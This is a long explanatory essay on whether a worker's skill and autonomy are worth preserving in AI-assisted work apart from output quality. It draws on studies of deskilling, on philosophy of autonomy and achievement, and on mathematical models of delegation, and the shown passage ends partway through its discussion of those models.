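# Preserving human skill and sovereignty in AI-assisted work as a goal distinct from output quality

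## What it means to value a worker's skill separately from the work produced

AI-assisted work is work that a person does together with an AI system, such as a chatbot that drafts text or a program that suggests a diagnosis, while remaining answerable for the result. A tool can improve the result, with a better report or code that arrives sooner, and still leave its user less able to do the work, to judge it, or to turn the tool down. Assessing the work only by its result would miss that loss. Physicians, philosophers and sociologists of work have all written about whether the loss matters in itself or only because it will damage later results, often using the same words in different senses.

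Suppose two junior analysts at an investment fund, Ines and Paul, each have a day to assess whether a shipping company can repay its debts. Ines reads the accounts, builds a cash-flow table and writes up her conclusion. Paul pastes the accounts into an AI system and hands in what comes back. Their reports arrive at the same time, with the same correct conclusion and equally clear explanations. The reports are equal in output quality, meaning how good the finished work is regardless of who or what produced it.

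Ines and Paul differ in what they can do next. If a client forbids outside software, Ines can still assess the next company, but Paul cannot. If the AI's draft counts the one-off sale of a ship as regular income, Ines has a good chance of noticing because she has built such tables herself, while Paul would need luck to catch it. And if the AI gets worse or its price triples, Ines can go back to working without it. Paul has the same right to refuse it, but he would probably lose his job if he did.

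Real cases come close to this. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, a paper on medical training, cite a second-year resident who had a flawless AI-written note but struggled to explain its reasoning. Crowston and Bolici (2025), in *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems*, describe an experiment by Kim and Kang with 97 mutual fund analysts, half of whom had an algorithm that rated each fund and listed the factors behind the rating. The algorithm improved recommendations in simple cases but made the written explanations worse, especially among junior analysts, whose reports became shorter and less coherent. So the constructed example's assumption that the output is identical does not always hold in real work. In Kim and Kang's experiment, the difference was visible in the explanations, though someone who checked only whether the ratings came true would have missed it.

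### Skill with and without the tool

Two measurements separate Ines from Paul. Assisted performance is how well a person does a task with the AI available. Unaided performance, the usual measure of skill, is how well the same person does it without the AI. A gain in one need not carry over to the other. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD review which found that, in several studies, people did better while they had generative AI but showed no matching advantage, and sometimes did worse, once they lost access.

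Delegation means handing a task, or the thinking in it, to the AI. Some authors call this cognitive offloading. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), a mathematical study of repeated AI use, measures it as the fraction of tasks a person hands over in a given period. This measure is convenient for equations but poorly suited to someone who takes part in every task and hands over only the reasoning. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, focus instead on the kind of work delegated. They argue that handing over rote tasks can free a learner's attention for harder ones, but handing over clinical reasoning puts that skill at risk.

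Deskilling is losing an ability through lack of practice. Never-skilling, as in Paul's case, is failing to gain an ability because the AI did the work that would have taught it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing these two terms together with "mis-skilling", which means learning a faulty skill from the AI's errors.

Deskilling and never-skilling require different tests. A deskilled analyst scores worse unaided than she once did, so a before-and-after test can detect the loss. Paul has no earlier score to compare, so only a comparison with people who learned without the AI would reveal the gap. Never-skilling can also affect experienced workers. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that a clinician with long general experience may still meet a presentation she has never learned to recognize.

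### Two ways the goals diverge

Someone who cares only about output can still worry about Paul's missing skill. Suppose, with invented figures, that delegation saves him four hours a week, or 200 hours over a 50-week year, and that about once a year the AI fails on a job that a skilled analyst would have rescued, which loses the fund 300 hours. Delegation then loses the fund 100 hours a year overall. If the failures come only every second year, the expected loss from them falls to 150 hours a year, and delegation gains the fund 50. Paul is the same in both cases, but to such a person his missing skill would be worth having only in the first, because all of its value comes from the failures it would have prevented.

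Skill has instrumental value when it is useful for something else, such as catching errors or coping with an outage. People who appeal to this value are weighing output now against output later. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to AI tools for scientists, says that a junior researcher who delegates the reading of the literature may never develop a judgment of the field. The loss of skill can also go unnoticed for a long time. The central hypothesis of *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) is that heavy reliance on AI may keep performance acceptable while the underlying skill weakens, and that the weakness may show only when the task changes. A manager who wants only good reports could accept all of this, because the disagreement is only about how likely the loss of skill is to harm output, and when.

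The non-instrumental value of a skill is its worth apart from any output it secures. Someone who believes skills have this value can think that Paul has missed something even if the AI never fails, and no amount of data on the fund's results would show that he hasn't.

We can find out which kind of value a person has in mind by asking whether they would see any reason to keep the skill if the AI were always available and always better.

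In this supposition, "better" must mean that a skilled person could add nothing, even by checking. Actual AI systems can be very good without meeting that standard. Crowston and Bolici describe an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which expert recruiters with a less accurate AI were more likely to evaluate the applications carefully themselves. They judged better than recruiters who had a more accurate system and did not check it. The recruiters' skill still improved the output, so such a case can't show whether skill has value apart from the output.

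Someone who thinks a worker's skill is worth preserving only for its further benefits values it only as a means. Anyone who thinks it would be worth preserving without those benefits has to explain why, perhaps because exercising a developed ability is part of living well, and has to say how much output they would give up to preserve it.

Most practical writing doesn't address whether a worker's skill has value apart from the work it produces. The physician who writes as samirgrovermd thinks that some never-skilling in medicine, where doctors never learn a skill at all, is almost certain, because it is inefficient to insist on manual work when a safe, regulated, automated solution exists. He asks which skills doctors are willing to lose and which they must keep at a baseline for safety. The question is sensible, but it values skill only as a means to safety, so doctors could give up every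 skill if the work were just as safe without them.

### When skill and sovereignty conflict

Paul's inability to refuse the AI is a loss of autonomy, separate from his inability to read a balance sheet. Autonomy is acting on reasons and aims that one would endorse on reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes it as living by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own, free of manipulation. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* (1998) distinguishes autonomy as a right from autonomy as the actual condition of governing oneself. Paul has the right, but he does not fully govern himself because he cannot refuse the AI.

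Sovereignty at work means having both the authority and the practical ability to decide which work stays one's own, to judge what the AI produces, and to work without it. *Position* (2026), a paper on treating AI as part of the self, uses "cognitive sovereignty" similarly, for what people need to govern their own tools. It warns that someone can lose this and still look productive.

Preserving a worker's skill can conflict with respecting her sovereignty. Suppose that Ines, after ten years, decides she would rather spend her days with clients and lets the AI build every cash-flow table. Her unaided performance falls. She has knowingly deskilled herself and may never regret it. Now suppose the fund switches to a version of the software that withholds its table until the analyst has built one by hand. Designers use the term "friction" for effort that a tool deliberately leaves to the user or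 asks of them, for example by giving a hint instead of an answer. The friction would preserve Ines's skill but override her decision. Philosophers commonly treat a person's autonomy as a barrier to unchecked paternalism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry on autonomy notes. Designers of AI tools disagree about when, if ever, they may override a user's autonomy.

Sovereignty only partly supports Ines's choice to delegate, though, because it includes the practical ability to work without the AI, and she loses some of that ability with each year of delegation. *Position* calls the point at which reclaiming independent judgment becomes too difficult to attempt the "Sovereignty Trap". It therefore matters a great deal whether Ines could reverse her decision with a month's practice or could not reverse it at all.

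Paul is worse placed, since he never had the skill and can hardly know what he is giving up. Beginners are poor judges of their own ability. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year medical students working with simulated patients, in which 95 to 98 percent overestimated how well they had done. That is a reason to give a novice's choice to delegate less weight than an expert's, but it is far from enough to show that somebody else should choose for him.

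### Braverman on who controls the work

Much of the medical writing on deskilling treats it as something that happens within the individual. *Ontological deskilling* describes one group of such accounts, in which a machine takes over a task and the person's skill then fades from lack of practice. Older writers on factories and offices asked who had arranged for the machine to take over. Braverman (1974), a Marxist who had worked as a coppersmith and pipefitter, argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* that managers deliberately removed skill from jobs because skilled workers are expensive and hard to control.

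His main example is Frederick Taylor, the American engineer behind "scientific management". A machinist in Taylor's day started from a drawing and decided for himself how to cut the metal. Taylor counted twelve variables in lathe work, including the hardness of the metal, the depth of the cut and the shape of the tool. Beginning at the Midvale Steel Company in 1880, he ran at least 30,000 tests over twenty-six years to find the best combinations, and he put the results into a slide rule. His machinists then had to follow instructions derived from the tests instead of using their own judgment.

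Braverman drew three principles from this. Managers collect the workers' knowledge and turn it into rules. They separate "conception from execution", so that planning no longer happens on the shop floor. Then they use their monopoly on this knowledge to control each step of the work.

The first machinists to receive those instructions presumably still knew how to cut metal, but they had lost the authority to act on that knowledge. In a footnote on workers' control, Braverman describes the opposite case. Employees who have the authority to elect directors and vote on production, but lack the technical knowledge, still depend on "experts" and can only choose among them. Neither group has sovereignty in the sense given above.

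Braverman, who writes of humanity's "birthright of conscious and masterful labor", objects to the loss of skill in itself rather than to any loss of output. Ford's moving assembly line replaced all-round mechanics with men who each performed one simple operation, and within three months in 1914 it cut the assembly time of a Model T to a tenth of what it had been. Workers had already been leaving as the new methods came in, and turnover reached 380 percent in 1913. They could leave because other local shops still offered less mechanised work at similar pay, but they lost that option as competitors adopted the line. The turnover is unclear evidence of how much they valued skill, since the line also let managers force the pace. But it does show that workers' power to refuse a way of working depends on what other jobs are available, as well as on what they can do.

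Critics have replied that he overstated deskilling and neglected reskilling, and paid too little attention to workers' own experience and resistance. John Bellamy Foster's introduction to the 1998 edition reports these objections while defending the book. Early evidence on the first objection was mixed. An earlier version of the review quoted above, Crowston and Bolici's *Deskilling and upskilling with generative AI systems*, reports that Attewell and Rule found both deskilling and upgrading in 1984 and thought it difficult to tell which predominated.

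### When AI deskills a job

Crowston and Bolici try to predict which of the two will happen. They break AI-assisted work into steps: the worker assesses the task, gives the system an input, evaluates the output, then accepts it, edits it or tries again. Expertise can matter in the input, the evaluation and the editing. When the input is ready-made, the output is easy to judge and little needs editing, an expert has no chance to use what she knows, so a novice performs almost as well, which they call a levelling effect. When those steps demand expertise, the AI may widen the gap between expert and novice, which they call a multiplier effect.

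They illustrate the model with published studies, five of which appear here.

| Task | Input to the AI | What the worker evaluates | What the worker edits | Crowston and Bolici's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Taken from the customer's chat | Whether a suggested document fits the problem | Nothing | Deskilling |
| Professional writing | The task prompt, unchanged | Whether the text is suitable | Little or nothing | Deskilling |
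| Billing codes for medical records | Taken from the record | Whether the code is right | Accepts, rejects or adds codes | Skill maintained |
| Rating mutual funds | Preset | The recommendation and its main factors | Works the factors into a report | Skill maintained |
| Selling credit cards, with an AI making the first call | Preset | Nothing | Nothing | Automation and upskilling |

In the support study of 5,179 agents, the AI raised issues resolved per hour by 14 percent overall and by 34 percent among novice and low-skilled agents, while experienced agents gained very little. Among the medical coders, the more experienced gained most because they could dismiss wrong suggestions faster. In the credit-card case, the AI handled the routine screening call and left people the harder job of closing the sale, at which top agents were 2.8 times as likely to succeed as bottom ones. Crowston and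 Bolici found no study in which better prompting gave more experienced workers an advantage, though in one experiment consultants with some training in writing prompts did somewhat better than those without it. The ability to evaluate and use the output did seem to matter in several studies.

Crowston and Bolici define "deskilling" as a property of the job, meaning that the work left for the human requires less skill than the original job did. A support job that a newcomer can do nearly as well as a veteran has been deskilled in that sense. The support figures don't show whether any person has lost a skill or failed to gain one, because they measure agents while they are using the AI. A new agent who resolves 34 percent more issues may be learning the veterans' methods from the suggestions, or may be passing the suggestions along without learning anything. Crowston and Bolici call it an open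 question whether non-experts who use such a system learn to do the task independently. They also note that if an employer's work keeps changing and no experts are left doing the task, it is unclear who will learn the answers to the new questions.

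## Why a person's own ability might matter when the output is just as good without it

Crowston and Bolici ask who will learn a changing job once no experts are left. A similar question arose about control rooms in the 1980s. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the industrial psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about plants where machines ran the process and people stood by in case the machines failed. The philosopher Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, explains that an operator can recall what she knows quickly only if she uses it often, and that she builds that knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it worked. Voss, who writes about software, cites Bainbridge's further point that the present generation still benefits from the skills of the manual operators, which the next generation will not have.

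Bainbridge's argument can run as follows:

1. Automated systems sometimes fail, and a person must then take over.
2. Taking over requires a skill that people keep only through regular practice.
3. Automation removes the routine work that gave them the practice.
4. So anyone who wants the work to go well in the long run has a reason to keep people practising.

A better machine makes this problem worse in one respect, because it fails less often and the person backing it up is more out of practice when it does. The philosopher Appiah (2025), in *The Age of De-Skilling*, compares this person to a lifeguard who spends most days watching capable swimmers in calm water. He also points out that not everyone needs to have a reserve skill. The US Naval Academy brought back basic training in navigation by the stars for fear that an enemy might jam GPS, and a few sailors who can use a sextant may be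 enough for a fleet. By the same reasoning, the investment fund needs some analysts like Ines, but Paul doesn't have to be one of them.

Bainbridge's argument for keeping people in practice depends on automation sometimes failing, as it did in the plants she wrote about. It therefore doesn't apply to the test case of an AI that is always available and always better. It covers only the skills needed to take over from a machine, such as flying by hand or building a cash-flow table without software, and only for as long as somebody may have to use them.

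### Knowing whether the AI is right

Addy Osmani, an engineer at the AI company Anthropic, gives a reason to keep skills even when AI is better at them. TechRadar's *'Skills you stop exercising are going to go away'* quotes him: "Regardless of how much AI helped, a human has to take responsibility." Osmani also describes how a reviewer gradually stops meeting that responsibility. She reads one answer carefully, skims the next, looks only at the outline of the one after, and eventually can't explain a line when somebody asks about it.

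Someone who is responsible for a piece of work should be able to judge whether it is sound, which takes much of the same skill as doing the work. So people who are responsible for an AI's work should keep that skill.

How closely the ability to check work is tied to the ability to do it depends on the task. Appiah describes a study in which people sorted pictures of two kinds of wren and two kinds of woodpecker with suggestions from an AI. They had good intuitions about birds, and they and the AI did better together than either did alone. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people's intuitions were poor, and they made the results worse by second-guessing the AI. A weak checker can therefore be worse than no checker. If Paul can't read a balance sheet, the fund gains nothing by asking him to sign off on one.

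Unlike Bainbridge's argument, this one still partly applies in the test case. Nobody's checking improves anything there, but someone has to find out that the AI is always better. With loans, the fund can count defaults over the years and compare the AI's record with the analysts'. There is no similar count for a legal opinion or a work of history, and only people who understand the subject can judge how good it is. Some of them would have to keep that understanding at least until they had established whether the AI is always better, and they would need it again whenever the AI or the subject changed. The argument therefore covers only the skill of appraisal, in a small number of people, in fields where measurable results don't show how good the work is.

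In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) effectively argue that in some fields the output can't be just as good without a person's own ability. They write mainly about soldiers. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy combatant who can lawfully be attacked and still miss the facts that would make a decent soldier hold fire. A good soldier sees such facts without applying a rule, and Wood and Rebera think that no rule could capture what he sees. If one could, they say, engineers would probably have built it into the system already. This inference is weak, because machine-learning systems already do many things for which nobody has written a rule. Wood and Rebera themselves explain that such systems pick up patterns no human put there. They may well be right about today's targeting systems, but the lack of a written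 rule doesn't show that no machine could do what the soldier does.

Osmani's word "responsibility" also suggests a reason for a person's own ability to matter that doesn't depend on catching errors. The philosopher Shannon Vallor holds that people can't exchange reasons with an opaque AI as they can with each other, because it has no conception of its own program to discuss. *Shannon Vallor, The AI Mirror*, a review of her book, reports her conclusion that this disrespects people who value reasoning with others. Her example is Multivac, a computer in Isaac Asimov's fiction that predicts so well that democratic decisions become pointless.

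Suppose a client asks Paul why the shipping company is a safe borrower. He can read out the AI's explanation, but even if the report is correct, he can't answer the next question himself. So this reason for skill still applies in the test case, at least for decisions where the people affected are owed an answer from someone who takes responsibility for it. It doesn't justify preserving the whole craft, though, because a doctor might understand a diagnosis well enough to defend it without being able to reach it alone. And if the AI could answer every question truthfully, only the wish to hear the answer from an accountable person would remain, which some clients have and others don't.

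### Depending on a tool that someone else controls

Skill also affects what people can refuse. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, quotes Matt Beane of the University of California at Santa Barbara as saying that when specific knowledge and roles disappeared in the past, the people whose jobs centred on them had fewer job opportunities and usually lower pay. The magazine expects AI to push wages down too, since people with little training can use it to do the same work.

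A worker's bargaining power depends partly on where else she could work, as it did for Ford's workers. If her own skill fades, she can no longer move to an employer who doesn't use the AI tool, and the tool also makes her easier to replace in her current job. She therefore loses pay and a say in how she works.

The argument about bargaining power is surprisingly weak in the test case. If the AI is always better and also cheap, no employer will pay Ines extra for being able to work without it. She has lost bargaining power, but keeping her skill would not have preserved it, because skill gives a worker bargaining power only while someone will pay for it. Any protection would have to come from elsewhere, such as a union or a contract.

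The fund's position towards its AI supplier is different, because the fund can benefit from a skill it doesn't sell. Suppose, with invented figures, that a year of credit reports is worth $100,000 to the fund when the AI writes them, and $70,000, after the extra wages, when its own analysts write them by hand. The supplier can then charge at most $30,000 before the fund goes back to working by hand. If nobody at the fund can do the work any more and no rival supplier exists, the supplier can charge nearly $100,000. The analysts' skill therefore saves the fund up to $70,000 a year even though nobody uses it and the AI's reports are better. An AI that is always available could still become more expensive, so this argument holds unless the test case also guarantees the terms. It applies to skills that an organisation could fall back on at a bearable loss.

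A political version of the argument doesn't need the supplier to raise the price at all. Philip Pettit, the political philosopher best known for it, defends a view of freedom as "non-domination" in *Republicanism* (1997). A slave with a kindly master may go through life without a single order he dislikes, and he is still unfree, because his comfort depends on the master's mood. Applied to tools at work, the reasoning is:

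1. People are unfree to the extent that someone else can interfere in their choices at will, whether or not that person ever does.
2. Whoever controls a tool that a worker can't do without can interfere in this way, by altering it, withdrawing it or attaching conditions.
3. So a worker who can't do without such a tool is less free, even if its owner treats her well.

Everyone depends on farmers and power stations, and it would be strange to call that a loss of freedom. Pettit's defenders can answer that the threat to freedom is unchecked power, which these suppliers lack. No single farmer can starve Paul, and a regulated power company can't cut him off because it dislikes him. So the result in the test case depends on why the AI is always available. Paul is still at the supplier's mercy if it is available because the supplier is generous, but much less so if a law or a competitor guarantees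 it.

This also shows that the argument gives little support to skill in particular, since skill is only one of several safeguards against dependence on a supplier, and often not the easiest to acquire. Appiah remarks that a language model is, in one sense, a fixed set of numbers that a person could download to a laptop. If Paul had his own copy, he would no longer depend on the supplier, even if he never learned to read a balance sheet.

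The case for keeping one's own ability is stronger where people need knowledge to contest what an institution does with AI. Open Canada's *The Human Dimension of Canada’s AI Strategy* discusses a national plan, announced in June 2026, to raise business adoption of AI from just over 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034. It warns that institutions will reorganise around systems that people "can neither fully understand nor challenge independently". Buying software from a second supplier would not give citizens the ability to tell when a decision about them is wrong.

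### Achievement, and whether the AI is part of the achiever

So far, skill has mattered as a means to output, money or freedom. Philosophers who write about achievement value it more directly. Ferdman uses an example from Thomas Hurka and Gwen Bradford, in which being on the summit of Everest is valuable because of the abilities that went into climbing it, so someone who arrives by helicopter doesn't get that value. In Bradford's account, an achievement is a difficult process that competently brings about a result. If an AI does the difficult part, the person has the result without the achievement. She has then lost something good, even if the result is identical, provided that achievements are among the things that make a life go well.

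Work can go on producing valuable things while people contribute so little that none of them can claim much credit. John Danaher and Sven Nyholm have called this the "achievement gap". Interviewed by Tubali in *The hidden cost of letting AI make your life easier*, Nyholm says that AI is neither good nor bad for meaning as such, but that it becomes a threat if it takes over the meaningful activities and leaves people the meaningless ones.

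Appiah retells two cases in which the output was still good but the workers felt a loss. In the 1980s Shoshana Zuboff visited pulp mills whose operators had once judged the pulp by touch and now watched numbers on a screen. One of them said it was like riding a powerful horse while somebody behind him held the reins. Richard Sennett found bakers in Boston who made good bread by tapping icons and knew that they weren't really bakers. These remarks suggest that people care about more than the product, but they don't separate the value of achievement from the value of control. The mill operator was complaining about losing control at least as much as about no longer judging the pulp by touch.

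The achievement argument holds in the test case, since people still climb mountains they could reach by helicopter. Its weakness is that almost any difficult activity can provide achievement. Ines could get hers from chess or from winning over a hostile client, and she would have no reason under this argument to go back to cash-flow tables unless she had made them her life's work.

Some achievements would also be out of reach whatever a person did. A surgeon may be proud that a patient is alive because of her. If an AI would have saved the patient anyway, and more reliably, her skill can no longer make that difference, however much she practises. Surgery would become more like sport, which people can value for its difficulty. The argument therefore covers skills that people find worth exercising because they are difficult, but not the satisfaction of being needed.

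Someone might reject the contrast between what Paul does and what the AI does. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in "The Extended Mind" (1998) that a mind can include things outside the skull. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps addresses in a notebook. He always carries it, consults it easily and trusts what is written in it, so they think the notebook is part of his memory. In 2025 Clark applied the idea to generative AI and argued that it is human nature to build thinking systems out of brains and tools. Appiah makes a similar point about couples in which one partner remembers the birthdays and the other knows where the passports are. On this view, Paul with his AI may be a good analyst, and testing him without it is like testing an accountant without paper.

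The objection is fairly easy to answer for present systems. Otto wrote the addresses himself and accepted them when he did, while Paul receives new conclusions that he has never examined and shouldn't trust automatically. But in the test case, Paul should trust the AI's conclusions automatically, and the AI is always available. The objection is therefore strongest in the same case that the non-instrumental arguments have to address.

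Even if the AI is part of Paul, writing the report isn't an achievement on Bradford's account, because it has become easy for him. His political position would also be worse, since the supplier who updates the software would be altering part of his mind.

### Judgment and character

Vallor introduced the phrase "moral deskilling" in 2015 for the loss of abilities such as moral attention and judgment when technology removes the occasions to practise them. A lecture of hers at the University of Oslo asks which is the better goal for ethical AI, machines that are humane toward us or machines that help us become more humane. A worker who takes the second goal seriously could reason like this:

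1. People acquire judgment and moral habits only by using them on real cases and answering to others for the outcome.
2. Work supplies many of those cases.
3. An AI that settles the cases takes the practice away.
4. Having judgment and a good character is part of being a good person, and is not just a means to correct decisions.
5. So the worker loses something even if every case comes out right.

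The claim about practice has several sources of support. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) calls two systems "weakly equivalent" when they produce the same outputs, and "strongly equivalent" when they also go through the same kind of process. That process includes failed attempts, returning to a problem over time, tolerating not knowing, and having other people challenge how one has framed the question. Paul's report is weakly equivalent to Ines's, but he skipped everything that would have made him competent. However, the paper defines intelligence as this process, and a definition can't show that the process is worth having, so someone could accept the paper's terms and still be content with Paul's report.

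The philosopher Sasha Mudd tries to supply the missing value. According to SmarterArticles' *The Output Standard* (2026), her paper "Beyond Technocentrism" uses "output standard" for the practice of judging thinking purely by its products. Institutions adopt this standard, she argues, when they benchmark an activity and then describe it as its output, so that an essay becomes a deliverable. Once a machine can produce the output more cheaply, the human activity looks like waste. Because the institution now measures only outputs, it never finds a reason to reconsider.

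Mudd argues against this by drawing on Kant's lectures on education. On this account, people make their rational powers their own only by exercising them. They develop judgment by giving reasons in public and facing criticism, and through repetition they form a character, including a tolerance for being wrong. She concludes that "output equivalence should not therefore be taken to entail normative substitutability", meaning that even if a machine can produce the same essay, it doesn't follow that it should replace the person's writing. In an abstract on the same theme, *From Technocentrism to Humanism*, she warns that machine learning threatens the virtues societies depend on by confusing people about what human intelligence is and why it matters.

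This argument would hold even if AI were perfect. Nobody can be honest or attentive on another person's behalf, so an AI that always recommends the honest course doesn't make its user honest. But the argument applies to a fairly narrow range of work. A manager who has to tell an employee why she was passed over for promotion practises candour and tact, and loses that practice if an AI writes the message. Preparing a cash-flow table gives much less practice of this kind. Perhaps it taught Ines to report figures that nobody wanted to hear, but that would count only if it carried over into the rest of her life, and she could learn it in other ways. The argument is strongest in jobs like nursing, teaching, management and soldiering, where the work itself raises moral questions.

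Some Kantians go further and hold that people have a duty to develop their capacities. Aylsworth and Castro argued in 2024 that a student who has ChatGPT write a humanities essay violates a duty to cultivate her own humanity. Martin Sticker, in *The Formula of Humanity and AI Use*, prefers to ask whether people who use AI treat others as mere means. He also objects that Aylsworth and Castro's argument uses "humanity" ambiguously and leads to the absurd conclusion that every student should specialise in the humanities. They reply to him in *Using AI, Using Humanity* (2026).

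The absurdity objection matters outside universities because a duty to develop one's abilities should not require developing all of them. Kant treated self-improvement as an "imperfect" duty, which gives people some choice about how and how far to fulfil it. This avoids the absurd result, but it also means that the duty rarely forbids any particular act of delegation. Ines can hand over her tables without breaching the duty if she is developing herself in some other way.

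### What the client is owed

When doctors practice their skills on real cases, the results affect patients. A patient comes to a clinic to be treated, not to improve the doctor's character, so if AI would treat him better, he seems to have a claim to it. A book reviewed in the New Statesman (2025) concludes that AI can and should replace doctors, at least in primary care, because it would be better at noticing subtle signs and diagnosing correctly. Appiah applies the same principle to bowel examinations. One study found that after a period of using AI, doctors detected fewer polyps when they worked without it, but pooled data from 24,000 patients showed that AI raised detection by roughly 20 percent. Appiah says that if doctors and AI together save lives, doctors would be irresponsible to work alone out of pride.

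This seems right, and it firmly limits the arguments from achievement and character. A doctor who gives a patient worse care for her own development is using him, unless he has agreed to it. While AI systems still fail, she can argue that future patients need her to stay in practice, but in the test case they don't need her to.

Yet the duty concerns what the client receives, and much of the practice that maintains a skill doesn't change that. A doctor can work on old cases with known answers, or reach her own diagnosis before she looks at the AI's and then go with whichever is more reliable. This takes time, and someone has to pay for it. The client has a fair complaint if Ines bills him for a day spent building tables that the AI would have built in a minute, but much less of one if the fund treats those hours as training and pays for them itself.

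When the AI's output and the professional's are equally good, the duty to the client is no reason to prefer either. The choice can then depend on arguments about skill, as long as the client isn't kept waiting.

### A good life and the surroundings it needs

Ferdman's own argument is about whole lives. She separates skills from capacities. Hunting, basket-weaving and coding are skills, and losing them may be harmless. The capacities are more basic: to know and reason, to care for others and act morally, to create, and to exert one's will in the face of difficulty. She treats their loss as always a cause for worry. Her reasoning can be put in four steps:

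1. A good life consists partly in developing these capacities and using them well.
2. People develop them slowly, by practising alongside others who know how and who think it worthwhile.
3. Surroundings in which AI takes over most occasions for practice, and discourages people from looking for new ones, prevent that development.
4. So such surroundings make people's lives poorer, even when the AI serves them well.

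Ferdman's main example is the AI personal assistant. Suppose a woman asks one for a plan to change careers, refines what it proposes and follows it. Ferdman thinks the woman has become a plan-follower rather than a plan-former. She has deliberated less and taken less initiative, and if the plan fails she can blame the assistant instead of learning from it. If she had asked a friend instead, the conversation might have deepened the friendship. Ferdman says that even if the plan is good and fits the woman's values entirely, following it would be worse for her than forming her own.

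So the argument still holds in the test case, and excellent advice may even make the problem worse, since the woman then has fewer reasons to stop asking. But the argument gives little reason to object to any single act of delegation. Ferdman accepts the washing machine, and she accepts an assistant that keeps a person's calendar, provided the person uses her capacities elsewhere. She worries about the combined effect of delegating writing, searching, planning, navigation and entertainment. On this view, Ines can give up her tables if her days with clients exercise her reasoning and her care for people. Paul is closer to trouble because he hands over the reasoning in his job, but he may still reason for himself outside work.

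Whether AI narrows whole lives in this way is a factual question, and Ferdman presents it as a risk. She offers evidence that smartphones have left young people struggling with everyday skills, which she acknowledges is tentative. The losses may also be easier to see than the gains. Hedoin, in *AI and Individuality*, discusses a user's remark that he can describe at once what AI takes away from something he has done for years, while the benefit became obvious only afterwards.

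Not everyone agrees that undeveloped capacities make life worse for someone who is content without them. Ferdman doesn't want to blame such a person. She says it is unrealistic to expect people to be "virtuous superheroes" who resist a convenient tool by willpower, and that society is obliged to provide surroundings that encourage people to develop their capacities. This approach spares Paul the blame, but it also means that someone else decides what his surroundings should encourage. The same problem arose when the fund's software made Ines build a table she had chosen to delegate.

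### Which losses matter

Appiah thinks most deskilling is benign in the long view. His essay distinguishes several kinds, and they fare very differently in the test case.

| What happens to the skill | Appiah's examples | What there is to regret if the AI is always available and always better |
|---|---|---|
| The equipment it served disappears | Telegraphy, linotype | The achievement it offered |
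| A machine takes over drudgery | Scrubbing laundry, long division | Nothing |
| The job needs less skill, so more people can do it | Baking bread from a touch screen | The bakers' craft and their higher pay |
| People move on to harder work | Pulp-mill operators who forestall problems, accountants who turn to tax strategy | The harder work, which the AI also does better |
| A reserve ability fades | Pilots who freeze when the autopilot does, navigation by the stars | A safeguard against whoever controls the tool |
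| Capacities that make people human fade | Judgment, imagination, empathy | The capacities themselves |

Much of Appiah's reassurance comes from examples of people who moved on to harder work. When spreadsheets arrived, accountants stopped adding up columns and spent the time on tax strategy and risk. They could do this because spreadsheets were no good at tax strategy. An AI that was always better would be better at tax strategy too, so the history of earlier tools is a poor guide to the test case. That history is more relevant to the present, to the extent that AI systems still leave people something harder to do.

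Appiah and Ferdman also make the line between a dispensable skill and a human capacity look cleaner than it is. People always exercise judgment on something in particular, as a baker does on dough and Ines does on the accounts of shipping companies. They can lose any one of these skills without much harm as long as they keep others, but if they lost them all, they would have nothing left to exercise judgment on. This gives people a reason to keep some demanding skills, though it doesn't determine which ones.

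Belshaw (2026), in *On deskilling, mis-skilling, and never-skilling*, thinks the key question is who decides. He suggests calling it "unlearning" when a person chooses to let go of a skill that no longer has any value for her. Ines could unlearn how to make her tables if they had stopped mattering to her, but Paul can't, because he never learned to make them.

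## Mathematical models in which better output today lowers skill tomorrow

A person can lose a skill without deciding to give it up. Suppose Ines assigns each kind of task to herself or the AI, depending on which has recently done it better. Each choice is sensible, but together they may leave her unable to do the work. Four mathematical models from 2025 and 2026 show how this can happen. They differ in who makes the choice: a worker who goes by results, a manager who foresees every consequence, the designer of the AI, or a firm whose workers can leave.

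### Delegating whatever the AI does better

In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, a person faces a long series of similar tasks and delegates some of them. Two quantities change over time. S is her skill, meaning her unaided performance on a scale from 0 to 1, and p is the fraction of tasks she delegates. Skill follows the equation

dS/dt = S(1 − S) × [(1 − p)(1 − S) − d·p·S]

and delegation follows

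dp/dt = k·p(1 − p) × [(1 − S)² − (1 − A)²]

The left-hand sides are the rates at which skill and delegation change over time, t. A is the AI's skill on the same scale, d is how strongly delegation reduces skill, and k is how fast she adapts her delegation to the results she sees.

The term (1 − p)(1 − S) represents learning. She learns only from tasks she does herself, and she learns more the further she is from perfect, because she has more errors to correct. The term d·p·S represents forgetting, which grows with the share she delegates. In the delegation equation, (1 − S)² is her expected error on a task and (1 − A)² is the AI's, so delegation rises whenever the AI's expected error is smaller than hers. The factors S(1 − S) and p(1 − p) keep S and p between 0 and 1.

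Her starting skill matters only because she adjusts how much she delegates in response to the results. With d at 2, someone who always delegates 30 percent ends up at a skill of 0.54, whether she began as a novice or an expert.

With the model's default settings (A = 0.5, d = 2, k = 3), skill and delegation both stay constant at only one point inside the range, where skill is 0.5 and delegation is 1/3. There, she and the AI are equally good, so she has no reason to delegate more or less, and her learning exactly cancels her forgetting. This is a saddle point, so starting points along one line lead to it, but from anywhere else she drifts to either full skill and no delegation or no skill and full delegation.

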